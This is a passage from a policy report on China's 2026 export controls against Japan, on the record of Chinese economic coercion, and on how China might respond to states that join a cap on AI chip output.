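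Chinese exporters have their own reasons to refuse Japanese customers. They face fines for a prohibited shipment and often cannot trace a material through several Japanese companies to its final use. Anli Partners describes exporters that restrict everything as a precaution because they cannot tell whether their products count as dual-use. In January, the Japanese law firm Nishimura & Asahi noted press reports that Chinese suppliers were already telling Japanese importers that they might stop exports, even though the order's wording refers to military use.

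Officials appear to have approved export licences for some materials and withheld them for others. Germanium also requires a licence, yet shipments to Japan had hardly changed by the summer. If exporters' caution about Japanese customers were the whole explanation for the fall in other materials, germanium shipments should have fallen too.

Early reports were less clear than the later customs data, which established how selective and lasting the restrictions were. *Japan seeks support as fears rise over China's rare earth grip*, on Mining.com, reported that in the days after the ban, one Japanese importer had heard of no halt in licensing. The president of a magnet company said deliveries of neodymium magnets were taking three to four months instead of one to two, but blamed controls China had introduced earlier.

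### What yttrium does inside a chipmaking machine

Chipmakers carve patterns into a silicon wafer with plasma, a gas that an electric field has broken up into charged and highly reactive particles. The gas often contains fluorine, which combines with the silicon to form another gas that a pump can remove. But the same particles also corrode the walls of the chamber, and specks of wall material can fall on the wafer and ruin the chips.

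Toolmakers therefore coat the walls and other exposed parts with yttrium oxide, a ceramic that withstands fluorine plasma much better than silicon or ordinary glass. The coating still wears away, so factories regularly replace or recoat the parts. A shortage of yttrium affects machines already in use as well as new ones. Jacobs reports in *The world is running out of yttrium* that chip factories also use thin yttrium oxide films as insulating layers.

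A shortage in Japan would eventually affect chip factories elsewhere, because Tokyo Electron's customers include manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. Chinese factories could therefore also have to wait for parts. China may think this risk is small because its domestic yttrium supply is plentiful and cheap, which would help its toolmakers produce some of the parts themselves.

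The cut would probably affect chip factories slowly. Unlike a carmaker without Nexperia's transistors, a chip factory with a worn chamber can keep using it, accept more defective chips or have the part recoated with material from another country. Richard Thurston, chief executive of Great Lakes Semiconductor, expected longer waits and higher costs even if factories did not shut down immediately.

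### How much yttrium Japan has left

On 20 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japan could run out of yttrium within months, with shortages possible by the end of the year. According to the account in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, a Japanese official said that the time left was months rather than years and that there were limits to using less. The official warned of a systemic risk to the world economy if nobody acted.

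Two days later Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara denied that Japan was about to run out of yttrium. But UA.News reported that an industry ministry representative had told AFP that global supplies had stopped. That overstated the shortage, since China exported 934 tonnes in nine months.

Neither Kihara nor the Financial Times' sources gave a figure for the stocks, but the import data indicate how quickly companies may have been using them. According to Skillings, the 204 tonnes imported in the first half of 2026 were 74 per cent less than in the first half of 2024, which means Japan imported about 785 tonnes in the earlier period. If its needs had stayed the same, companies would have had to cover a six-month shortfall of about 580 tonnes by drawing on stocks or using less. How long they can continue depends on how much they held at the start, and estimates made in late 2025 of the stocks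 outside China ranged from one to twelve months of consumption.

Tokyo also had reason to make the shortage sound urgent when it asked Washington and large American companies to put pressure on Beijing, and to play it down in public to prevent panic buying. Yuriy Humber, head of a Tokyo consultancy, said in Engineering News' *Corporate Japan's rare earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (2026) that the government wanted to keep the problem quiet to avoid giving China "the early win". Kihara's denial and the Financial Times report can both be accurate if Japan still had some months' supply in October but no secure way to replace it.

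Companies have described risks much more often than lost production. In May and June 2026, companies mentioned rare earths in nearly 200 filings to the Tokyo Stock Exchange. In more than two-thirds of these, they said export controls were harming their business or could do so later, though some of the warnings were precautionary. The watchmaker Citizen warned that long restrictions could affect its production, then told Reuters that they had not yet done so. Omron, which makes medical devices, said the effect on its production and earnings was not significant. A large electronic-parts maker told the news agency Kyodo in the autumn that it was using its stocks to keep production going.

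No company quoted in these reports confirmed stopping a chip line for lack of Chinese material, whereas the Nexperia dispute stopped car production within weeks. Larger stocks and purchases from other countries have probably delayed the damage in Japan. According to Skillings, manufacturers had secured about two-thirds of the rare earths they needed, and the shortfall could last into 2027.

Forecasts for the whole economy are even less certain. Takeshi Higashifukasawa, chief economist at Mizuho Research Institute, put the cost of China's 2010 restrictions at about 0.9 per cent of Japan's GDP and said the effect could be worse this time. That figure seems very high for a halt of a few weeks, unless it includes the worldwide price increases that followed. Humber expected a full year of restrictions to cause big problems.

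### Why the truce did not protect Japan

Japan was not a party to the October 2025 truce between Trump and Xi, and the truce left the April 2025 licence requirements in force. The January 2026 order was a separate measure against Japan, so China could keep the truce without changing the order.

American companies still felt the effects, because they buy parts that Japanese suppliers make with Chinese materials. The day before a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Vice-Premier He Lifeng to resume rare-earth exports to Japan, according to diplomatic sources cited by Nikkei Asia and relayed by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. One American concern was the supply of advanced medical scanners. American officials did not disclose He Lifeng's answer, and a Japanese diplomat said the pressure was not easing.

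Trump raised the matter with Xi again in Washington in September. He said the restrictions on Japan were hurting American industries and indirectly violated the truce, according to Jiji Press's *Trump Reportedly Asked Xi to Talk with Takaichi*, which summarises a report in the South China Morning Post. Xi replied that China's relations with Japan should be separate from its relations with the United States, and warned of a revival of Japanese militarism. Trump also suggested Xi meet Takaichi, but Xi was not receptive.

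American and Japanese officials formed a rapid-response group for critical minerals that month. American officials pressed He again over rare-earth deliveries on 6 November, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Three days later China extended the truce with the United States and left the measures against Japan in place.

China had little reason to agree to Washington's requests. It could protect the truce and still punish Takaichi by easing supplies to American buyers while restricting those to Japan. Its yttrium exports to the United States roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, although they remained far below their level before 2025. American pressure would have been stronger if Washington had made the truce depend on deliveries to Japan, but none of the accounts of the talks suggests that it did.

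### The deposits on dichlorosilane

China also acted against dichlorosilane, which Japan sells to Chinese chip factories. Dichlorosilane is a flammable, toxic gas that contains silicon, hydrogen and chlorine. It reacts in a heated chamber and leaves a thin solid film on the wafer, such as silicon nitride or polycrystalline silicon. Makers of both logic and memory chips use it.

MOFCOM opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane on 7 January 2026, the day after it banned dual-use exports for military use. From 8 September it required Chinese importers to pay a deposit of 99.2 per cent on the gas from Shin-Etsu Chemical and most other Japanese suppliers, and 80.8 per cent on the gas from Denal Silane, a joint venture between Denka of Japan and Air Liquide of France. MOFCOM's announcement gives the formula:

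deposit = customs value × deposit rate × (1 + import VAT rate).

The importer would pay a deposit of about $112,000 on a $100,000 shipment from Shin-Etsu, assuming China's standard VAT rate of 13 per cent. This more than doubles the money the importer needs to buy the gas, although it can recover the deposit if the final ruling imposes no duty.

Jiji Press's *China Imposes Antidumping Measure on Chip Material from Japan* describes the ruling as apparently part of the pressure campaign. Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026) reports MOFCOM's insistence that it followed Chinese law and WTO rules. The case has a commercial basis. Chinese producers complained that imports from Japan had grown between 2022 and 2024 while prices fell by 31 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China launches anti-dumping probe into dichlorosilane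 imports from Japan*. The alleged dumping took place between July 2024 and June 2025, before Takaichi became prime minister, so the producers may have wanted a duty even without the dispute. But MOFCOM chose when to open the case, and the date makes a link to the dispute likely.

The deposits are some evidence that China does not always spare goods its chip industry needs, since Japan leads the world in the purest grades of dichlorosilane. But Chinese factories have other suppliers. South Korea overtook Japan as China's largest foreign source in 2025, and in July 2026 Japan supplied a third of China's imports, worth $2.6 million, according to The Straits Times' *China hits Japan with anti-dumping measures on chip chemical*. The deposits may also help Chinese producers win customers at home, as Li (2026) argues in *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*.

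As with Micron's memory chips, China acted against an input it could replace. It required a deposit rather than banning imports, so factories that need the Japanese gas can still buy it at a much higher cost. There is no sign that China imposed similar measures on Japanese photoresists or chipmaking machines, which would be harder to replace. Dichlorosilane sales to China are tiny, so the case cannot show how much harm to its own chip industry Beijing would accept.

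### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

Takaichi has not retracted the remark, but in January 2026 she made her position sound less absolute. She said that Japan would not automatically join a war between China and the United States, though abandoning American forces could undermine the alliance.

In November Takaichi travelled to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, her first visit to China since the dispute began. Xi shook her hand but did not hold talks with her. Asked whether Japan would intervene in a conflict over Taiwan, she declined to answer a hypothetical question and said that Japan's 1972 position had not changed, according to Khaleej Times' *Did China give Japan's Prime Minister Takaichi a frosty reception at APEC?* (2026). In the 1972 joint statement, Japan said it understood and respected Beijing's claim that Taiwan is part of China. Her reluctance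 to repeat the remark may be a small success for Beijing, although earlier Japanese prime ministers handled the question the same way.

The export ban, both lists and the dichlorosilane deposits remain in force. MOFCOM should finish the dichlorosilane investigation by 7 January 2027 but can extend it by six months. The export ban has no set end date.

Japan is meanwhile seeking supplies that will take years to arrive. The government is considering spending about 300 billion yen (almost $2 billion) over five years from fiscal 2027 to extract rare-earth mud from the seabed near Minamitorishima, a remote Pacific island, according to Report's *Япония направит почти $2 млрд на разработку редкоземельных металлов* (2026). The money would pay for a special ship and port facilities. Japan also agreed with the other G7 countries in June to coordinate stockpiles, and it has begun some recycling projects.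 These measures are unlikely to replace much Chinese yttrium or dysprosium before current stocks run low.

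## How often retaliation has worked and what has blunted it

Researchers who have compared many disputes mostly conclude that Chinese economic coercion seldom changes the target government's policy. Nearly all their cases date from before 2023, when China usually closed its own market and rarely withheld materials, so the conclusion may not hold for the export controls China has used since.

### The eight disputes in the CSIS study

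*Deny, Deflect, Deter* (Reynolds and Goodman, 2023), a CSIS study, compares eight disputes in which China targeted Japan and Norway (both 2010), the Philippines (2012), South Korea and Mongolia (both 2016), Australia (from 2017), Canada (2018) and Lithuania (2021). Reynolds and Goodman chose disputes that differed in cause, method, severity, length, prominence and outcome, and they acknowledge that the eight are not a random sample. The study therefore shows a range of possible outcomes but cannot establish how often each occurs. It also leaves out threats that China never carried out and pressure aimed only at private companies.

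Reynolds and Goodman give each dispute two ratings. The tactical rating covers China's immediate aim, such as the release of a prisoner. The strategic rating covers its wider interests, which suffer if the target moves closer to Washington or buys less from China. Both ratings are judgements, which they explain case by case. Overall, they rate China's result as a loss against Australia and Lithuania, a mixed loss against Japan, South Korea and Canada, mixed against Norway, and a mixed win against the Philippines and Mongolia.

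Their verdict that coercion "simply is not very effective" depends heavily on the strategic rating. On tactics alone, China lost outright only to Australia and Lithuania and got at least part of what it wanted in the other six disputes. A government deciding whether to defy Beijing might care more about those six results than about the damage China later did to its own reputation.

The two best results for China came against weak targets. Mongolia was in a recession when it apologised for a visit by the Dalai Lama and promised not to invite him again. Against the Philippines, China gained control of Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef, but it had also sent armed ships, so the bans on banana imports alone do not explain the result.

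The economic damage was small in all eight disputes. According to research that Reynolds and Goodman cite, sanctions start to affect a target's behaviour when they cost about 2 per cent of its national income. Australia lost about $4 billion of sales to China in the targeted goods, but sold $3.3 billion more elsewhere, which left a net loss of less than 0.3 per cent of its exports. Norwegian salmon reached China through Vietnam, and Canadian canola through the United Arab Emirates.

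China also kept the damage to itself low. It blocked Australian coal, but imports met less than a tenth of its coal needs at the time. It bought nearly 80 per cent of Australia's iron-ore exports but did not restrict them, because Australia supplied over 60 per cent of China's iron-ore imports. China spared Korean memory chips in 2017 and Dutch chipmaking machines in 2023, probably for the same reason.

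### What the larger datasets count

Counts of Chinese coercion are not comparable because studies define a case differently. Adachi, Brown and Zenglein (2022), in *Fasten your seatbelts*, counted 123 cases between February 2010 and March 2022 for MERICS, a German research institute on China, treating each measure against a company or industry as a separate case. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) counts individual actions, including diplomatic and other non-economic ones. Its first dataset has 152 cases from 2010 to 2020, according to The Strategist's *Pushing back against the Chinese Communist Party’s coercive diplomacy*. A later one has 73 actions from 2020 to 2022, including 21 against Australia, 11 against Lithuania and eight against Taiwan, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Australia top target of Chinese trade restrictions, says think tank* (2023). The CSIS study counts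 the Australian dispute as a single case.

ASPI's researchers are slightly less dismissive of coercion than CSIS. Hunter, Impiombato and Lau (2023), in *Countering China's coercive diplomacy*, summarise the later dataset as "mixed success", since most governments stood firm but some gave in. Frederick and Shatz (2022), in *Countering Chinese Coercion*, also call the results mixed. *China's economic coercion*, a 2022 European Parliament briefing, reports that experts agree China has mostly failed to change its targets' long-term positions. These studies draw on many of the same disputes, especially the Australian and Lithuanian ones, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

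The MERICS count by Adachi and colleagues excludes tit-for-tat disputes, in which a country restricts trade with China and China restricts trade in return. It could therefore omit Chinese retaliation against foreign chip controls.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) examines when governments use coercion, not whether it works. It scores every pair among 80 economies by how unequal their power over each other is in trade. In 32 of 36 decisions to start coercion, the country applying it was the stronger side. Very unequal relationships account for 71 per cent of the episodes but only 31 per cent of all pairs. Using trade data from the time, the only exception among the American and Chinese cases is China's action against Japan in 2010. Japan's economy was then nearly as large as China's, but Japan got most of its rare earths from China. Measures of overall trade power can miss the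 threat from a single scarce material.

### Governments that gave way in advance

All these counts can miss governments that drop a policy because they fear punishment. Suppose, hypothetically, that China privately warns ten governments. Four abandon their plans at once. The other six go ahead and China punishes them, after which one gives in. Counting only those six disputes puts China's success rate at 17 per cent, but the true rate is 50 per cent because five of the ten gave in.

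Adachi and colleagues concede that they do not capture such decisions and that coercion could be significantly more effective than their cases suggest. They add that companies may lobby their own governments on China's behalf, as Toyota arguably did in 2024 when it warned Tokyo about critical minerals. The Stimson Center's *Economic Coercion from the People’s Republic of China* argues that this "chilling effect" tends to be overlooked.

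A few cases suggest that Chinese pressure may have worked. Nineteen states stayed away from the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize ceremony for the dissident Liu Xiaobo after China asked foreign dignitaries not to attend. In 2014, while China was still restricting imports of Norwegian salmon, Norwegian leaders declined to meet the Dalai Lama. Neither case involved a policy that would have been hard to give up, and some of the 19 states might have stayed away anyway.

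*How China’s silent coercion has Europe sanctioning itself*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that European policymakers avoid broad trade defences against Chinese goods for fear of retaliation, so Beijing gets its way without acting. But the evidence is mostly European inaction, which has other possible causes, such as disagreement among member states and the interests of companies that sell to China. By the autumn of 2026 the EU was preparing to use safeguards, which are temporary limits on surging imports, in more industries, so if fear was holding Europe back, it was not doing so completely.

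The counts can also miss failures. About a fifth of the MERICS cases were threats that China did not carry out, including warnings to European governments over excluding Huawei from mobile networks. CSIS leaves such threats out. A warning that a government ignores without consequence is a failure, so including it would lower the success rate. Because the counts can miss both successes and failures, the true rate is unknown, and the omissions are not evidence that it is high. The Netherlands and Japan went ahead with chip controls in 2023 despite public threats. Japan's hesitation in 2024 is the most plausible success for a private threat, and it is known only because officials talked to reporters.

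### Whether formal export controls work better

Reynolds and Goodman wrote in 2023 that China had largely refrained from using its new legal instruments and had rarely restricted exports, and Adachi and colleagues also call export restrictions rare. The older studies therefore mainly show that closing the Chinese market seldom works, and lost customers are usually easier to replace than a scarce material.

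China's clearest success with export controls since then was against the United States. According to a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised by Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site, the rare-earth restrictions of 2025 disrupted car supply chains and forced Washington to seek a truce. The truce delayed the American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China won this concession on technology controls largely in return for suspending rules it had announced only three weeks earlier. But Washington kept its main chip controls and tightened them again in November 2026.

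Harsher and longer restrictions against Japan have not produced a retraction. The evidence so far suggests that when China withholds materials, it does more damage and gains more bargaining power than when it closes its market, but the evidence does not yet show that governments reverse their policies more often.

Xue Gong of RSIS considers policy reversal too narrow a test of whether retaliation works. On this view, Beijing also punishes a government to warn others and to look firm at home, and it accepts that some customers will leave for good. Legal export controls, on the same view, strengthen the warning because they are hard to undo. This is a plausible account of motives, but almost any punishment sends a message, so it is hard to say what would count as failure. Legal controls also do not always last. China suspended both its minerals ban on the United States and its October 2025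 rules within a year of issuing them.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the disputes described in the earlier sections, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Target | Trigger | Measure | Duration | Cost to the target | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2010 | Arrest of a Chinese captain near disputed islands | Undeclared halt in rare-earth shipments | 5–10 weeks | Unknown; prices later rose worldwide | Captain freed; claim to the islands kept |
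| South Korea, 2016–17 | Agreement to host an American missile-defence system | Tour ban, shop closures, limits on entertainment | About 15 months; some limits lasted for years | About 0.35% of GDP in lost tourism | "Three noes"; system kept |
| Netherlands and Japan, 2023 | Controls on chipmaking machines | Threats | – | Hardly any | None |
| United States, 2023 | Chip controls | Partial ban on Micron | Since May 2023 | Loss of Micron's data-centre business in China | None |
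| All buyers, 2023 | Probably the allied chip controls | Licences for gallium and germanium | Since August 2023 | A short interruption at first | None |
| Japan, 2024 | Possible tighter chip controls | Private threats | Summer 2024 | None known | Perhaps a delay |
| United States, 2024 | Wider chip controls | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | 11 months, then suspended | Higher prices, indirect supply | None before the 2025 truce |
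| All buyers, 2025 | Probably American tariffs and technology controls | Rare-earth licences; rules on foreign-made goods | Licences since April 2025; rules suspended | Shortages and high prices outside China | American rule on subsidiaries delayed |
| Taiwan, 2025 | Blacklisting of Huawei and SMIC, or Taiwan's wider politics | Eight entities barred from dual-use goods | Since July 2025 | Little | None |
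| Netherlands, 2025 | Intervention in Nexperia | Ban on exporting finished chips | 4 weeks at its strictest | Stoppages at carmakers; no total known | Dutch order suspended; court measures kept |
| Japan, 2025–26 | Prime minister's remark about Taiwan | Travel and seafood limits, dual-use ban, near-halt in some metals | Over a year | Shrinking stocks; no confirmed stop of a chip line | No retraction |

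No producer state in these cases permanently abandoned the policy that set off the dispute. Japan came closest to full compliance when it released the captain in 2010, while South Korea and the Netherlands made smaller concessions they might have made anyway.

### Were chip controls punished less than other disputes?

China retaliated more harshly against the producer states over territory, defence and Taiwan than over chip controls. It withheld goods or closed its market over such non-chip disputes in 2010, 2016 and 2025. It only criticised the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, and its response to Taiwan's blacklist was at most a ban that the targets could easily absorb.

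Japan offers the best single comparison because the country is the same but the trigger differs. Its 2023 equipment controls directly harmed Chinese industry, but China responded only with threats. In response to one remark about Taiwan in 2025, China withheld several metals from Japan for most of a year. China needed Japanese machines both times, but by 2025 it had more legal instruments, more toolmakers of its own, and fresh evidence from its dispute with Washington that withholding rare earths could work.

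These cases prove little about whether China retaliates more severely in political disputes than over chip controls. Of six cases, three were political disputes (Japan in 2010, South Korea in 2016 and Japan in 2025) and three concerned chip controls (the Netherlands in 2023, Japan in 2023 and Taiwan in 2025). The three political disputes drew the severe measures. If the type of dispute made no difference, any three of the six would be equally likely to be the severe ones. There are 20 ways to choose three cases from six, so the chance of this exact pattern would be 5 per cent.

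That looks less convincing if the cases are classified differently. China said it listed the Taiwanese entities because of separatism. If Taiwan is moved to the political group, only two chip cases remain, and the chance that both fall among the three mild outcomes is 3 in 15, or 20 per cent. The Netherlands and Japan also acted under one deal with Washington, so they are arguably a single case. The chance that this case is mild is then 2 in 5, or 40 per cent. The calculation excludes Nexperia because in that dispute the Dutch neither challenged China's territory or security nor restricted chip sales to it.

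Larger datasets show the same pattern. Adachi and colleagues find that 75 per cent of their cases, including all the Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese ones, concern what they call traditional red lines (sovereignty, national security and territory). These three governments excluded Huawei from their 5G networks without suffering economic coercion for it, while China threatened European governments over the same decision. However, the datasets include only occasions when China acted or threatened to, so the high share of sovereignty disputes could partly reflect how often governments provoke Beijing on that subject.

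China's reasons for coercion have also widened. *The expansion of China's coercive diplomacy*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, attributes the growth in coercion since about 2018 mainly to perceived violations of China's expanding "development interests". That phrase, which also appears in Chinese trade law, could easily cover access to AI chips.

China did respond to chip controls with costly measures against the United States, which designed them. Besides banning mineral sales, China reopened its review of a takeover by Nvidia a week after Washington widened its controls in December 2024, as Kumar notes. It had approved the deal in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers, which the American controls then made impossible. The Dutch and Japanese may therefore have escaped such measures because they looked like reluctant followers, not because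 Beijing regards chip policy as minor.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is a law for responding jointly to economic coercion, and the Netherlands is the only producer state that can use it. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, after China blocked Lithuanian goods, and it came into force on 27 December 2023. The law defines coercion as restricting trade or investment, or threatening to, in order to pressure the EU or a member state into a particular choice. Informal measures and failures to act also count, according to an Al Jazeera explainer, so unanswered licence applications could qualify.

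The procedure has four steps:

1. **Examination.** The Commission looks into a case at the request of an affected party or on its own initiative, normally for no more than four months.
2. **Determination.** The Commission proposes a finding of coercion to the Council, where national ministers vote. The Council has up to ten weeks and needs a qualified majority, which includes at least 15 of the 27 member states. If it finds coercion, the Commission asks the foreign state to stop.
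3. **Engagement.** The Commission seeks a settlement through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or similar means, provided the other side acts in good faith.
4. **Response.** As a last resort, the EU can restrict the state's access to its market for goods, services, investment, finance or public contracts.

The Nexperia ban appears to fit the definition, since China restricted trade and demanded that the Dutch withdraw their order. The EU still did not use the instrument, probably in large part because of the timetable. The first two steps take more than six months at their usual limits, and formal talks begin only after that. The strictest phase of the ban lasted about four weeks. Carmakers would have needed either the chips or another supplier before the Council had voted.

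Voting is another likely obstacle. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, examines 27 episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest directly affected only seven member states, and 12 members do not appear in the data. Countries that have lost nothing must therefore vote for a finding that could expose their own exporters to retaliation. The Dutch government also had reasons to be patient, because it was negotiating with Beijing and the American truce had already brought some relief.

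This weakness was partly deliberate. The first draft let the Commission determine coercion and impose countermeasures by itself. According to Reynolds and Goodman, some governments worried that small states with little Chinese trade would then provoke Beijing at everyone else's expense, and the Council took those decisions for itself. GTPO proposes letting the Commission determine coercion while governments keep control over countermeasures. That would remove one early vote, but a government that fears Chinese retaliation could still object at the end.

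Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, blame politics for the problem and say the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion. Schaupp also wrote the GTPO paper, so the two papers are not independent. France and Germany have nevertheless called for a new rapid-response mechanism, and the Commission planned to present a scheme in December 2026 to support member states that are coerced. Sharing the cost could make it easier to find 15 votes.

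Reynolds and Goodman doubt that retaliating against China would deter it. They argue that Chinese coercion usually does so little damage that a proportionate response would not impress Beijing, while a much larger one would not be credible. ECFR's *Beijing hold’em* uses the events of 2025 to argue the opposite. It credits Washington's quick counter-escalation with bringing about the pause in the October rules, and argues that Europe could also use its trade and technology as leverage. The American example is encouraging only for very large economies, which might include the EU if it acted together, but not Taiwan or South Korea alone.

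### G7 coordination and trade law

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, condemned economic coercion in a joint statement in May 2023. Reynolds and Goodman had recommended a G7 coalition that would help targets instead of punishing China, for example by compensating their companies and opening other markets to them. Such help can begin before a dispute and does not require the helpers to restrict their own trade with China. It is better suited to a boycott than to a cut in supplies, because compensating companies does not replace the materials they need, such as yttrium.

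Allies have commercial reasons not to support each other against China. American coal exporters sold more to China when it blocked Australian coal, and Lithuanian laser makers lost customers to German, French and Dutch competitors. These companies did nothing improper, but each sale made it cheaper for China to keep up the pressure. Kumar expects Beijing to exploit these competing interests by granting relief to some members of a coalition and withholding it from others.

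In 2026 the G7 gave Japan and Europe limited help. Its members agreed in June to coordinate stockpiles. But when President Emmanuel Macron of France asked Trump at that month's summit to join forces against Chinese threats over European trade measures, the United States did not join, according to Minval Politika's summary. The EU then negotiated alone, and in October China agreed to moderate its hybrid-car exports, open its market to several European products and make rare-earth licences more predictable. So a large economy can win concessions without the G7, though it is too early to know whether the licences have become more predictable.

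The *Foreign Affairs* essay proposes an economic alliance in which pressure on one member would bring a joint response from all, much like NATO's mutual defence clause. It calls for Washington to drop its tariffs on allies first, to rebuild trust. South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands are not members of the G7, so any protection for these chip producers would have to extend beyond that group.

The WTO offers a slower remedy. At a 2021 review, several members complained that China's trade measures were opaque and sometimes followed political disagreements (Vanhoeymissen, 2025). Canada cited canola, which China had restricted over alleged pests. Published export controls are easier to challenge than such informal measures, but WTO rules allow exceptions for national security, which is China's stated reason for many of its controls.

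China imposed duties on Australian barley in May 2020 and on wine from March 2021, and Australia filed WTO complaints against both. China lifted the duties about three years after imposing them, in August 2023 for barley and March 2024 for wine, and Australia withdrew its complaints as part of the settlement. Relations had already improved under a new Australian government, so the complaints may mainly have given Beijing a way to back down without losing face.

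### How long a stockpile lasts

A stockpile works immediately and does not need anyone else's vote. How long it lasts depends on the gap it has to fill:

time to exhaustion = stock ÷ (yearly use − yearly supply from elsewhere).

A hypothetical country uses 1,200 tonnes of a metal a year and can still buy 300 tonnes a year from countries other than China, which leaves it 900 tonnes short each year. If it holds 450 tonnes in stock, it can cover the shortfall for six months (450 ÷ 900 = 0.5 years).

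Using less metal and finding new suppliers both make the stock last longer, and they help most in combination. If the country cuts its use by a quarter, to 900 tonnes, the gap shrinks to 600 tonnes and the stock lasts nine months, three more than it would otherwise. Doubling the other supply to 600 tonnes has the same effect. If the country does both, the gap shrinks to 300 tonnes and the stock lasts 18 months, a year longer than if it did neither.

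New mines and refineries take longer than that. Lynas does not expect to produce yttrium in Malaysia until 2028, two years after China's export ban on Japan began. To cover two years without using less or finding new supply, the invented country would need 1,800 tonnes, four times what it holds.

The formula treats the stock as available to every factory, but companies own much of it and tend to hoard when supplies are uncertain, as some Japanese magnet buyers did after 2010. One factory can therefore run out while another has a year's supply. The metal must also be in a form the factory can use, since a toolmaker that needs very pure yttrium oxide gains little from unrefined material.

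Chinese officials can make a similar calculation from the business information in licence applications. A stockpile deters them only if they expect it to last longer than they are willing to keep exporters waiting.

For a stockpile, the timing of purchase matters more than the cost of storage. At the 2026 price inside China, 450 tonnes of yttrium oxide would cost about $4 million. At the European price, which reflects the shortage, the same amount would cost more than $500 million, if that much were available.

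## What the record predicts for states that join an output cap

China has never had to respond to an output cap, so a forecast has to start with how much China would lose under one. That depends mainly on whether China belongs to the agreement and whether the other members may still sell chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese buyers. The forecast can then draw on earlier disputes, which show how closely China's retaliation has followed its losses.

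Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that two would cap chip production. One of these, the draft by Scher and colleagues, would halt any chip factory that inspectors could not track. Both proposals also include export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them. A cap without export controls is therefore mostly theoretical, though it is useful for separating the effects of the cap from those of the controls.

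### If China joins the cap

If China joined the cap, it would have to limit its own factories and could no longer catch up with the United States by building more chips. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that attributes only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to China, although many chips have no known owner.

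If a cap of six million accelerators a year were divided according to the newspaper's figures for each country's share, the United States would get 4.5 million and China 900,000. This five-to-one ratio would last as long as the cap did, however much Chinese factories improved.

A cap's effect on China would also depend on the unit it uses. Chinese accelerators are slower than Nvidia's best, so a limit on the number of chips would give China less computing power for each chip in its quota. Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. A cap in that unit would let China make more chips if each was slower.

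Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring China to an agreement. China would thus join either because it had won an acceptable quota or because staying out had become too expensive.

In either case, China would have better ways to defend its interests than an embargo. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and either country can veto the technical staff's decisions. Beijing would gain nothing by punishing Seoul for following rules that Beijing had approved. It might well punish a producer state that exceeded its limit or refused to join.

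This protection would last only as long as China remained a member. A government that had signed under threat might leave once the threat faded, and it could then retaliate against the states that kept the cap in place.

### If China stays out and can still buy

A cap that limited only other countries' factories would help Chinese chipmakers. Suppose those factories make ten million accelerators a year and Chinese ones make one million, or 9 per cent of the total. If the others cut their output to six million, China's share rises to 14 per cent even though its output stays the same. Prices would also rise, and foreign customers who could not get Nvidia chips might turn to Huawei. Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

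China would lose some foreign supply, but it buys few advanced chips directly. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American rules let Chinese companies buy nothing better than Nvidia's H200, and that the companies have ordered few of those (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad matter more. *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* (Miller) cites estimates that data centres abroad provide a fifth of the AI computing power that Chinese technology companies use, and that the share could reach a third next year. A cap would make that capacity scarcer and more expensive. But the American rule of November 2026 is meant to cut off much of it anyway, so the cap might add little.

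Chinese factories could not quickly take over the missing production. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. SMIC's monthly capacity grew about 10 per cent in the year to September, to the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers, but that figure covers chips of every kind.

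Beijing would have little reason to punish the signatories and some reason to keep quiet. It might still be tempted to withhold materials such as gallium or yttrium, because a shortage would cut foreign chip factories' output further and widen China's advantage. But the same factories make chips for Chinese phones and cars, so gaining market share this way would also hurt Chinese manufacturers.

The signatories are unlikely to tolerate such an arrangement for long, because they would give up revenue while China's share grew. The obvious remedy would be to stop selling China the machines it needs to expand.

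### If the cap comes with a ban on sales to China

A ban on sales would end China's remaining purchases of advanced chips and, if it covered cloud services, its access to rented computing power. If it also covered chipmaking machines, spare parts and repairs, Chinese factories would struggle to maintain their present output, let alone replace the chips China could no longer buy. China would bear these losses without any say over the cap. The ban would also single out Chinese buyers, so China's laws on discriminatory restrictions would apply to it much more clearly than to a limit on production.

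A complete ban would also remove much of Beijing's reason for restraint. In 2023 China could still buy Dutch and Japanese machines and have them repaired, and it wanted to protect that trade. Once the allies had stopped all of it, retaliation could no longer put it at risk. A ban on only the newest equipment would preserve some restraint, because each side could still make things worse for the other.

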